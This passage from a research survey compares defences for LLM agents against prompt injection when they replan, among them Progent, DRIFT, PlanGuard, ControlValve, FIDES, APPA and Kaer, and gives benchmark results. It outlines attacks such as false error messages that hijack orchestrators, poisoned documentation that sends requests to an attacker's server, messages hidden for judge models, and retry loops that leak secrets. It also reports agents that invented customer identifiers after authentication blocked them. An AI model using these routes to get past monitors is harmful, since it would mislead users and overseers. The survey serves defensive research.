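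With Progent, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without a defence. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell to 3.9%, from 70.3%. Utility stayed about the same on both. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every addition, to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore depended on the updating model (GPT-4o) rarely proposing permissions that an attacker could use, not on the solver's guarantee.

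On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. It fell to zero with a careful human reviewer, who the researchers assumed would refuse unrestricted money transfers and additions that named an attacker's address. On Agent Security Bench, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

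Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The share might be higher on tasks that require a new plan, since few AgentDojo tasks do. The researchers had also let the agent use common read-only tools without asking.

Xiang and colleagues criticize Progent because it lets a model that has read unrestricted tool results rewrite the rules. They cite the Progent paper under an earlier title, so they may not have seen the version with the solver. The solver addresses their criticism only if the approver can recognize a bad addition.

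### Comparing actions with the initial plan

DRIFT starts with a plan based only on the user's request. The plan lists the functions to call, in order, with a checklist for the values passed to each. If the agent calls a function outside this sequence, a model classifies it as reading data, changing data or interacting with a third party. DRIFT generally approves reading without further checks. For the other two types, a model receives the user's request and the planned and actual function sequences, and judges whether the agent is still working toward the user's goal. If the answer is yes, DRIFT adds the function to the plan. If it is no, DRIFT asks the user, though the experiments counted this as a refusal.

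A separate filter reads every tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the request. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent using GPT-4o mini and tested each version on AgentDojo.

| Parts in use | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and checks on departures | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
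| Plan, checks and filter | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Filter only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

Allowing departures restored three-quarters of the utility lost under the fixed plan, mostly on tasks with three or more steps, but it also more than doubled the attack success rate. The experiment doesn't show how many of the additional attacks succeeded because the model misjudged a departure and how many because DRIFT automatically approved read actions. The filter then stopped most of these attacks. With GPT-4o, the complete system reduced the attack success rate from 51.7% to 1.7%.

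Li and colleagues also examined six AgentDojo tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions found in outside data, such as a to-do list in an email. An undefended agent completed 25.7% of these, DRIFT 17.8%, and CaMeL none.

When the researchers wrote attacks to fool the filter, the success rate rose only to 2.1%, and an automated search for more effective wording did no better. They targeted the filter because they consider it the only part of DRIFT that an attacker can reach. Xiang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on DRIFT, disagree, arguing that an attacker may be able to steer the agent's sequence of actions so that a harmful departure looks reasonable to the judge.

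PlanGuard allows less change than DRIFT. Its isolated planner reads the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, then lists the calls it expects, including the values passed to each tool. The agent itself works normally and reads whatever its tools return. PlanGuard checks each call before it runs:

- If the call exactly matches an expected one, it runs.
- If the planner didn't expect the tool at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
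- If the planner expected the tool but with different values, a model decides whether the difference is harmless.

The last check is necessary because two models often write the same thing differently, such as `last_week` and `lastweek`. On the InjecAgent benchmark, it reduced PlanGuard's false alarm rate from 27% to 1.0% in direct-harm cases and from 38% to 3.3% in data-theft cases.

PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 72.8% to zero. Gong and Deng had instructed the agent to obey any command in a tool result, so that the model's own safety training wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. But InjecAgent's 62 attacker tools serve different purposes from the 17 tools its users need, so the name of the tool is usually enough to identify an attack. The result is therefore good evidence that PlanGuard blocks unexpected tools, but little evidence of whether the second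 model can catch an attacker who changes a value in an expected call.

Gong and Deng acknowledge this weakness. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that came by email, the isolated planner can predict a payment but not the correct recipient or amount. The second model also reads the reasoning the agent wrote before the call. The agent may have written it after reading the attacker's text, so the reasoning could make a false value look sensible.

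PlanGuard compares each call with a set of expected calls but, unlike DRIFT, doesn't check their order. An agent could therefore make the expected calls in the wrong order, or repeat one of them, and every call would still match.

### A grammar for teams of agents

ControlValve applies control-flow integrity to agents more directly. Before the agents start work, a model writes a grammar that defines the permitted sequences of agents. It also writes plain-language rules for the instructions each agent may receive. During the task, ordinary software checks the next agent against the grammar, and a second model then judges whether the call follows the rules for that step. Jha and colleagues designed it after finding that attackers could get past earlier defences in which a model checked whether an agent's actions served the user's goal.

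The false access errors that hijacked Magentic-One show why both checks matter. If the user only wants a summary of a file, the grammar can leave out the agent that runs code, so the orchestrator cannot pass the attacker's program to that agent, however convincing the false error is. If the task requires code, the grammar has to include the agent, and only the plain-language rules can prevent it from running the wrong program.

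The rules come from trusted information but can still be too loose. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an overly permissive rule stays in force for the whole task. When Mallick and colleagues tested replanning, ControlValve blocked 69.8% of attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 35.0% for an undefended Magentic-One.

After a refusal, ControlValve can try a different agent that the grammar permits, but it cannot add one that the grammar left out, even if the failure has shown that the task needs it.

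### Why no set of rules fits every recovery

Mallick and colleagues describe a dilemma for any defence that writes its rules before a task begins. If the rules cover only the expected plan, they block legitimate recoveries. If they cover every agent that might fail or be needed, they permit too much to be useful as a defence. The system could instead write new rules after each failure, but an attacker who influences the results can influence the rules. Mallick and colleagues compare such a system to a ReAct agent.

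The sales agent's initial rules allow it to request invoices from `/v1/invoices` and plot them. When the server returns "410 Gone", the agent needs permission to read the updated documentation and to request data from `/v2/invoices/search`. Fixed rules block requests to an attacker's address, but they also block both of these requests, so the user doesn't get a chart.

The initial rules could instead allow any address that the server or documentation provides, but then whoever wrote that text could send the agent to another server. A limit like COBRA's could prevent this by confining the agent to the billing company's own site. The agent could still read billing records unrelated to last week's sales, much as coarse CFI permits jumps that the program never needs.

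One such rule may be an acceptable compromise if the developer knows that endpoints sometimes move. But recovering from other failures requires other permissions, such as using a new kind of login, drawing the chart with a different program, or asking someone for access. Each permission the rules grant in advance gives an attacker another option.

Rewriting the rules after the error avoids this build-up of unused permissions, because a model could read the documentation and add only the new address. But if an attacker had changed the documentation, the model might add the attacker's address instead. Both updates would have the same form and come from the same source.

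Judging by their designs, none of the four defences avoids this problem. Progent's solver would classify either address as a new permission, so the approver would have to choose between them. Always refusing would leave the agent stuck, and always accepting would mean relying on the updating model to notice the attack. If the new endpoint were a separate read-only tool, DRIFT would probably approve either request without consulting its judge.

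PlanGuard's response would depend on how the developer had defined the tools. If the new endpoint had its own tool, PlanGuard would block the call because the planner hadn't expected it. If the agent used one general tool for all web requests, the second model would have to judge the new address without having seen the documentation. ControlValve's grammar would permit both requests if the same agent made them, and the decision would then depend on the plain-language rules.

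### A judge that sees only the change

Xiang and colleagues accept that fixed rules cannot settle such cases. A simple program can detect that `/v2/invoices/search` has replaced `/v1/invoices`, but it cannot easily determine whether the new endpoint serves the user's task or introduces a risky source of data. They think a model has to make this decision, provided the system restricts what the model reads and can decide.

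Under their proposal, the orchestrator keeps a structured record of the instructions the agent has carried out, those it intends to carry out and where each came from. When it wants to revise the plan, it submits the proposed change to a separate model. For the sales agent, the submission might look like this:

| Part of the submission | Content |
|---|---|
| User's task | Get last week's sales and plot the trend |
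| Old step | Request data from `/v1/invoices` |
| New step | Request data from `/v2/invoices/search` |
| Reason for change | Code 410 |
| Source of new address | Documentation page |

The judge only decides whether the change is justified, and it doesn't read the error message or the documentation page. An instruction planted on the page therefore never reaches the judge as text, although it may already have affected the orchestrator that proposed the change. Xiang and colleagues also hope that making a model reliable at this one narrow task will be easier than making it resist every possible instruction in every kind of text.

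The judge is meant to stop simple attacks and make successful ones difficult, but the paper doesn't claim it would be infallible. A sensible human assistant might likewise fall for a clever phishing email but wouldn't obey a random post on social media. The paper favors ordinary software wherever a clear rule is enough, and asking the user when the request itself is ambiguous. It is a position paper and doesn't test the judge.

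### What the judge can still get wrong

The judge's main difficulty is that a structured description can be false. Suppose an attacker has edited the documentation to give an address on a server with a plausible name. The submission has the same form as before, with "Documentation page" still in the table's last row, and it contains no malicious instruction for the judge to detect. Without the page or another source of information, the judge may be unable to tell which server belongs to the billing company. A rule that lists the company's servers would help more than a better model.

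Recording where a value came from helps only when the source itself is suspicious. For example, the judge should flag an address taken from an unrelated email. But the correct replacement for a retired endpoint normally comes from the server's message or the documentation, which an attacker would also want to change.

Xiang and colleagues' objection to DRIFT also applies to their own proposal. DRIFT's judge also reads the user's request and a description of what the agent has done, but not the raw tool results. If an attacker can mislead that judge by steering the agent's actions, they may also be able to mislead one that reads only a proposed change. Xiang and colleagues' judge would have more information, including where each instruction came from, but the attacker would still influence what the orchestrator proposed.

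A change that is relevant to the task can still be dangerous. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report. The report includes a command that downloads and runs a program, supposedly to reproduce the bug. Running the command would serve the developer's stated goal, so a judge that checks only whether the change helps the task might approve it, even though the program could steal passwords. Xiang and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to run the command may require a person or a company policy.

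Some parts of a submission may also have to contain free text. An attacker can fit little into a date or a status code, but could hide a message to the judge in a web address, a file name or the wording of a new instruction. Gong and Deng argue that a similar attack on PlanGuard's second model would be hard in practice, because the attacker would first have to make the agent copy the message exactly, and software would often reject the message as an invalid value. Their argument is convincing for dates and account numbers, but much weaker for the body of an email, which can contain any text.

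The judge can also be too strict. If it rejects every new address because it cannot confirm it is genuine, replanning gives the sales agent no advantage over a fixed plan.

### What happens after a refusal

Even a correct refusal leaves the task unfinished. If the judge rejects an attacker's address, the sales agent still needs the real one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. It found no system that responds to a violation by rewriting part of the plan to satisfy the rules. Most systems only block the action or stop.

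The nearest exception was Agent-C, which replaces a single forbidden tool call with a permitted one while the model is still writing it, but doesn't revise the steps that follow. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and its utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Agents can still fail at their tasks when a defence blocks most forbidden actions. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a defence stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions by agents that handled customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When an authentication check blocked them, they often made up customer identifiers and tried again. The study tested two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. They suggest, but have not tested, that models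 handle refusals poorly because they rarely encountered them in training.

The review probably understates how much work exists on repairing plans. Its 38 studies include none of the four defences compared here, and a repeat of the search found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed and all three screeners judged relevant. ControlValve makes a limited repair when it switches to another permitted agent. ARGUS goes further by giving guidance on how to meet the missing requirement. Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's task, but the agent has to find another route itself, with the attacker's text still in its conversation unless another defence has removed it.

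## Tracking untrusted data through replanning

An agent that keeps an attacker's text in its conversation needs a way to track what that text has influenced. Information-flow control labels data by trust or secrecy and restricts where the labelled data may go. The labels stay with the data, so a rule can still apply to a value many steps after the agent received it.

### How labels work

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$). When the agent derives a result from several inputs, the result takes the label of the least trusted one. Costa and colleagues write this operation, called a join, as $\sqcup$:

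$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U$.

A summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Secrecy labels work similarly. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text that combines the two.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Acme. The invoice came by email, so its contents are untrusted. It is for $400 and includes an account number. The user's list of saved payees, which is trusted, also has an account for Acme. Like CaMeL, the payment tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount.

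| Source of the recipient | Source of the amount | Recipient's label | Amount's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved payees | Invoice | Trusted | Untrusted | Payment goes through |
| Invoice | Invoice | Untrusted | Untrusted | Payment blocked |

A reference monitor, which is ordinary software that every action must pass through, checks the labels against the rule before the payment runs. Because labels record where a value came from and not whether it is correct, an attacker could still inflate the amount, and the monitor blocks a payment to the invoice's account even if the invoice is genuine. CaMeL has the same limits. A stricter rule could also require a trusted amount, but it would block honest bills as well as inflated ones whenever the agent has to read the amount from the invoice.

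The decision to pay also has a label. If the user says to pay only if the invoice is overdue, the due date on the invoice determines whether the payment happens, although the date appears nowhere in the payment itself. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this kind of influence implicit, and calls it explicit when the data itself, possibly in altered form, appears in the result. Under the strictest of Costa and colleagues' policies, a tool call with real consequences may run only if

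$\ell_{\text{call}} \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n = T$,

where $\ell_{\text{call}}$ is the label of the decision to make the call and $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments.

### Label creep

In an ordinary program, a decision can stop affecting which steps run. Suppose a program pays an invoice if it is overdue and then prints the user's calendar. While the payment branch runs, the monitor treats the program's current position as untrusted, and everything in the branch inherits that label. The program prints the calendar whether or not it paid the invoice, so the monitor can drop the label from the position after the branch, though values that the branch changed keep their labels. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) describes the same problem for secrets in a simple machine, which needs a special mechanism to lower the label safely after a jump that depends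 on a secret.

Tracking untrusted data is easy to get wrong even in programs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, although skipping a branch can reveal just as much as taking it.

A replanning agent has no point at which its branches rejoin, because it bases each decision on the whole conversation. If $L_t$ is the label of the conversation after step $t$, and $o_t$ is the tool result the agent reads at that step, then

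$L_t = L_{t-1} \sqcup \ell(o_t)$.

One untrusted result makes $L_t$ untrusted for the rest of the task. Suppose the sales agent's user also wanted the finished chart emailed to a manager. In the original plan, the decision to send that email was trusted. After the agent reads the billing server's error message and replans, the decision to send the same email comes from an untrusted conversation, so a strict monitor will block it.

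This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 tasks to find out how far a better arrangement of agents could limit it. They used no language model and counted the tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Direct connections between agents helped a lot because information passed through fewer agents. Using more agents also helped, though the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. But labels still spread when every agent had exactly the connections its task required. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax labels, which is called declassification for secrecy and endorsement for trust.

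More precise tracking might slow the spread, but a language model can combine everything in its context when it writes an answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open challenge to decide which parts of that context to label separately. It also suggests labels that estimate how much each source contributed. Such estimates can be wrong, so most designs with firm guarantees control what the planner reads instead.

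### Hiding results behind variables

Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, uses the variables and quarantined model of the dual LLM pattern, but hides a tool result only if reading it would make the conversation less trusted. The planner might receive an email's date but only variable names for its subject and body. It can open a variable, but then the conversation takes on that variable's label.

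FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as true or false, and record the type in the label. A policy may then let the planner act on a true-or-false answer from an untrusted email, since that answer carries only one bit of information. For example, the planner can check whether an email contains a meeting request, then create the event with details that remain hidden from it.

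After a tool fails, the planner sees any trusted parts of the failure report and has to ask about the rest. If the monitor blocks a call, the planner receives a message about the refusal and can try something else.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The ordinary planner reads every result.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
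|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with labels and rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with labels and rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The second row shows how much label creep can reduce task completion. FIDES recovered some of the loss, except in travel. Many travel tools could run on untrusted data anyway, and FIDES lost tasks there because GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

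No genuine injection succeeded against FIDES when it enforced its rules, compared with 21 when it didn't and 152 against the ordinary planner without rules. Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the result shows the rules work when the labels are right. They also left typed answers out of the experiment. The formal guarantee for secrets covers only direct flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about the secrets from those calls.

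### Placeholders and user alerts

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the agent in two. A trusted agent has full access to the tools but sees placeholders such as `#DATA0` instead of untrusted data. An untrusted agent reads the data with restricted access and returns its answers as further placeholders. If the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in the data, such as an installation guide, it must get the user's approval to read them. The system also alerts the user before untrusted data reaches a privileged tool or the final answer.

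Ordinary software tracks the placeholders, so untrusted text cannot enter the trusted agent's conversation without approval. In tests with four models, no attack succeeded, whereas at least one attack succeeded against an ordinary ReAct agent in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the system alerted the user, and in their comparison of alerts, the system raised about 1.5 per AgentDojo task. A user who approves alerts out of habit would get much less protection.

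Across the four models, the share of tasks completed without a successful attack rose from 28% to 56% on AgentDojo and from 3% to 68% on a set of command-line tasks. In most cases where only the ordinary agent completed the task, the model had used a placeholder incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. When the untrusted agent couldn't answer a question, the trusted agent learned that the request had failed but not why.

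### Passing only narrow types

A planner that sees only placeholders cannot base a decision on what they contain. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read answers from a quarantined model. To keep out free text, it requires each answer to be a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a list the developer wrote beforehand.

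In their shopping agent, for instance, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. In their bug-fixing agent, the planner learns the file, the line number and the type of bug without reading the public bug report. After a failure, such a planner could learn that a service has moved or how many seconds to wait, but only if the developer had anticipated those answers.

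In three case studies, no injection succeeded, and Jacob and colleagues describe the agents' utility as "strong, non-trivial". The guarantee covers injected instructions but explicitly excludes misleading data. A fake review can still get a score of 10, just as a false observation can lead an agent to take the wrong branch of a fixed plan.

Many small answers can also add up to a large leak. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, whose monitor runs inside a retry loop that it doesn't track. Whether the monitor blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. One bit is usually tolerable, but enough retries can reveal the whole secret. A replanning agent that tries again after each refusal can create a similar loop. This is a reason to limit the total number of bits as well as the size of each answer.

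### Reading in a separate branch

Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. It labels each conversation according to every message sent in it. A program can read untrusted data in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so the main conversation never contains the data. Discarding the copy is something like reaching the end of a branch in an ordinary program. The result from the copy keeps its label unless the program relaxes it with an explicit instruction, which a reviewer can find and check.

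The researchers proved in Lean, a proof checker, that a labelled input cannot influence any result that lacks its label, except through whether the program finishes. A second theorem shows that programs can relax trust labels without weakening the protection of secrets. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Utility matched that of CaMeL without its policy checks, which halve CaMeL's utility.

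*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that normally work in one conversation. For example, such an agent might need facts from a public bug tracker before it updates an internal database.

1. The planner starts a branch and fixes the form of its answer, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a list.
2. The branch receives a copy of the conversation with its current label, then reads the untrusted page. Only the branch's label changes.
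3. Ordinary software checks the answer against the form. It rejects free text and numbers without a set range.
4. The answer enters the main conversation, and the system discards the branch's conversation. Any email the branch sent remains sent.

The main conversation stays trusted only if the system's operator has decided to trust answers of that form. A hijacked branch can still give a false ticket number or pick the wrong severity level.

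APPA also tells the planner more after a refusal, specifying which requirement it hasn't met and what it may do about it. The planner might complete an earlier step, get approval for that one call, use a cleaned version of the data or move the reading to a branch. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data cannot overcome a refusal based on low trust, because new data can never raise the trust label.

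In tests with three models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Utility was 64% to 77% on AgentThreatBench, an existing security benchmark, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks. With the rules off, agents completed 90% to 93% of the Bench-Corp tasks, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 40% of runs. The rules therefore reduced utility only slightly on Bench-Corp, though the team had built that benchmark to exercise APPA's own features.

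APPA completed about twice as many Bench-Corp tasks as two versions of FIDES, but the FIDES policies in the test left out many of the benchmark's rules. With DeepSeek under normal prompting, one version of FIDES did better than APPA on AgentThreatBench (73% versus 64%).

### Planning once per request

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids label creep within a task by ruling out replanning. The planner writes a complete program for each request, and a checker works out the label of every value and branch before anything runs. Because the program is known in advance, a branch's label can stop applying when the branch ends. If the checker rejects the plan or a tool fails, the request ends and the planner receives no information about the reason. Girrens and Wang chose this design so that a planner couldn't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

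SPA lets a user's new request draw on earlier results. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to retrieve an Acme invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the planner receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. The account number is still untrusted, so the checker rejects a payment to it, whether the account belongs to Acme or to an attacker.

| Test | Rules | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
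|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With the rules on, the checker rejected the plan in about half of the runs, usually because the plan would have passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. Two attacks still counted as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan, so the benchmark's scoring is probably at fault.

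These results are weak evidence of how much security the labels add, because only four of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without them. Fixed plans had already stopped nearly all the attacks, which may have been weak to begin with. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because no injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 160 runs without a defence. The loss of utility is more informative, although Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger planner might find more plans that satisfy the rules.

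### Recovering from an error the planner cannot read

These defences can withhold the text that explains how to recover. *Twin Agent* (2026) similarly objects that designs that plan first are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering. Foerster and colleagues argue that FIDES is also limited when the untrusted data specifies the actions the task requires.

Kim and colleagues' experiments support the objection. When the trusted agent learned only that a request had failed, it gave up on the AgentDojo tasks but kept issuing commands on the command-line tasks, apparently assuming that a file was missing or a permission was wrong. The extra commands contributed to runs that took about three times as long as an ordinary agent's. The researchers suggest letting the untrusted agent choose from a set of predefined error messages.

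APPA's results also show how much an explanation can help. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. But the remedies explain refusals by APPA's own monitor, so their text is trustworthy, unlike an outside server's error message.

For many errors, the planner needs to know only the type of error. After a permission denial, for example, Woo and colleagues want the agent to stop and tell the user. A quarantined model could read the error message and choose its type from a list.

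The sales agent could handle its retired endpoint this way, with the new address hidden in a variable. A rule would still have to limit where the request may go, as with a branch written in advance.

The agent must also change the code that interprets the server's response, and a short list of categories cannot describe an unfamiliar data format. The planner could read the documentation, but that would make the conversation untrusted. Or a quarantined model could write the new code, and the agent could run it with access to the invoices but not to the network or other tools. The resulting chart would also be untrusted. A rule might let the agent show the chart to the user but require the user's approval before emailing it to the manager.

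## Fixed failure codes and limited plan repairs

In Kaer, a multi-agent system that Mallick and colleagues published in November 2026, a worker agent that fails reports what went wrong by choosing items from a fixed list. The planner receives only the chosen items, not any text the agent wrote. It can change the plan in only seven ways, and ordinary software checks the new plan before it runs.

### Plans and permissions

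A trusted registry lists each agent $A$'s capabilities $C_A$, such as reading files or running code, and the set $AP_A$ of agents that may receive $A$'s output. The user submits a task along with $C_T$, the capabilities that the task may use. The planner then writes a series of subtasks $S_1, \ldots, S_N$. Each subtask $S_j$ has an agent $A_j$, the capabilities $C_j$ that the agent may use, a plain-language instruction, and the earlier subtasks whose outputs the agent will receive.

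A plan is valid if every subtask meets four conditions:

1. $C_j \subseteq C_{A_j}$: the agent has the capabilities the subtask calls for.
2. $C_j \subseteq C_T$: the task may use those capabilities.
3. $A_j \in AP_{A_i}$ whenever $S_j$ uses the output of $S_i$: the first agent's output may go to the second.
4. A later subtask uses the output of $S_j$, unless $S_j$ is the last.

Software can check these conditions without a language model because none of them depends on what an instruction means. If a plan violates a condition, the orchestrator reports the violated condition to the planner and requests another plan. It abandons the task after a set number of invalid plans.

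The orchestrator runs the subtasks in order. Each agent works in isolation and receives only its own instruction and inputs, not the whole task or plan. Its tool calls pass through a gateway, which rejects any call outside the current subtask's capabilities. The gateway doesn't inspect the values the agent passes to a permitted tool.

### What the planner learns from a failure

An agent ends its subtask by reporting success with its output, or failure with one or more conditions from the fixed list. The gateway also adds conditions when it rejects a call, when a tool or model fails, or when an agent doesn't report back in time. The planner receives each condition as a failure template, a standard description with some suggested repairs. Mallick and colleagues wrote 13 templates, most based on an earlier classification of how teams of agents fail.

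| What went wrong | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Tools and time | Temporary fault; access denied; no report before the deadline; limit on time or calls reached |
| The instruction | Ambiguous; incorrect; needs a capability the subtask lacks; sets constraints that nothing can satisfy |
| The input | Document missing; required value missing; earlier result contradicted by evidence |
| The result | Information not found; result not confirmed as instructed |

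A failed agent also writes a progress report with the facts it has established, their sources and where it stopped. Only that agent can read the report, and only if it retries the subtask, so an agent that takes over the work starts without it.

### Seven ways to change a plan

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again unchanged |
| Revise directive | Gives a subtask a new instruction |
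| Rescope | Changes the capabilities a subtask may use |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent |
| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
| Rewire | Adds or removes a link that passes one subtask's output to another |

If $S_j$ fails, the planner proposes one or more of these operators. They must all apply to position $j$ or later, so completed subtasks and their outputs cannot change. The orchestrator applies the operators to a copy of the plan and checks the four conditions again. The copy replaces the old plan only if it passes. A repair that needs a capability outside $C_T$ also requires the user's permission.

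The checks are essential because enough insertions and removals could turn the remaining steps into almost any plan. A repair's instructions can also contain any text, though the planner writes them without having read an agent's output.

The repair budget is the number of failures per task for which the orchestrator may request a repair. Once the budget runs out, the next failure ends the task without an output. The task also ends if the planner proposes too many unacceptable repairs in a row.

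*GraSP* (2026) already uses five repair operators to make agents more reliable, and it limits how many steps and links a single repair can change. If a repair fails, GraSP falls back on full replanning or a ReAct agent. Such a fallback would defeat Kaer's purpose if it read the agents' reports. Kaer also checks each repaired plan as a whole. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety across whole plans, not just single actions, among the most important open problems.

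### A repair for the sales agent

Mallick and colleagues didn't test the retired billing endpoint, but it shows how a repair works. Suppose the original plan has two subtasks. A billing agent requests last week's invoices from `/v1/invoices`, and a coding agent plots the trend from the result. The server returns "410 Gone", and the billing agent reports that its instruction was incorrect, the condition for a named source that turns out not to exist. The planner proposes three changes:

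1. Insert a new first subtask, in which a web agent looks up the current invoice endpoint in the billing company's documentation. The two existing subtasks move to positions 2 and 3.
2. Rewire the plan so that the billing agent receives the web agent's output.
3. Revise the billing agent's instruction, so that it requests the invoices from the address it receives.

The orchestrator checks that the web agent can read documentation, that the task may use this capability, and that the web agent's output may go to the billing agent. The plan would be invalid without the second change because no later subtask would use the address. If the plan passes, the web agent starts work, and the coding agent eventually receives the invoices and writes code for whatever format they are in.

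One agent passes the new address to another as ordinary output, so the planner never receives it. This keeps the documentation's text out of the plan, but false documentation could still send the request to an attacker's server if the billing agent's tool can reach any website.

### The Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra to test replanning under attack. Each of its 14 tasks contains an obstacle not mentioned in the user's request. The obstacle in five tasks is an unreliable agent or tool, such as a broken document reader. In another five, the necessary steps become clear only during the work, as when fixing one error in a program reveals the next. In the other four, the planner has no information about where the data is or what form it takes.

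The benchmark also has 14 attacker objectives. Eight concern integrity, such as replacing the user's task or deleting database records. Two concern confidentiality, and four concern availability, such as locking a database. Some tasks lack the agents or resources that an objective needs, so there are only 164 pairs of task and objective. The researchers ran each task five times without an attack and each pair five times with an attack, which gave 70 benign runs and 820 attacked runs per system and model.

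The team's six agents handle web pages, files, code, the command line, databases and code repositories. In attacked runs, the file-reading agent is malicious and controls everything it reports. This attacker is more powerful than one who can only plant text in a file, because an honest agent might ignore that text.

The table gives each system's security, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker fails, and its utility without an attack.

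| System | Sol: security | Sol: utility | Terra: security | Terra: utility | DeepSeek: security | DeepSeek: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% | 88.0% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 41.4% |
| Kaer with free text | 75.7% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 60.0% | 72.3% | 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 34.3% | 78.7% | 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 84.3% |

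Sol and Terra are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the third model is DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kaer was the most secure system with all three, while Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every report, completed the most tasks. With the OpenAI models, Kaer was more secure than ControlValve and completed more tasks. With DeepSeek, Kaer stopped only ten more attacks than ControlValve out of 820 and completed nine fewer benign runs out of 70, so ControlValve looks like the better choice for that model.

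ControlValve's low utility came mostly from its plain-language rules, which rejected steps that turned out to be necessary. Removing these rules and keeping only its grammar raised utility with Sol to 75.7% but lowered security to 42.2%.

Small differences in utility may not mean much, because each figure comes from repeated runs of the same 14 tasks, and the runs of a task often succeed or fail together. The same team designed both Kaer and Cintra. The team measured utility only without an attack, so the results don't show how often users got what they asked for when an attack failed.

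### What the templates contribute

In the free-text version of Kaer, a failed agent explains what went wrong in its own words and the planner reads the explanation. The operators and checks stay the same, so comparing this version with the template version isolates the effect of the templates. The templates reduced successful attacks from 199 to 63 with Sol, from 194 to 98 with Terra, and from 227 to 165 with DeepSeek.

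The templates had a less consistent effect on utility. With Sol and DeepSeek, the free-text version, which lets the planner read an explanation, completed seven more benign runs each than Kaer. With Terra it completed four fewer (42 compared with 46), though a gap that small could easily be chance.

Results for individual objectives show where the templates matter. These are attack success rates with Sol:

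| Attacker's objective | Kaer | Kaer with free text | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a database's validation rules | 5% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Lock the database | 20% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Have a subtask reassigned | 23% | 54% | 46% | 91% |
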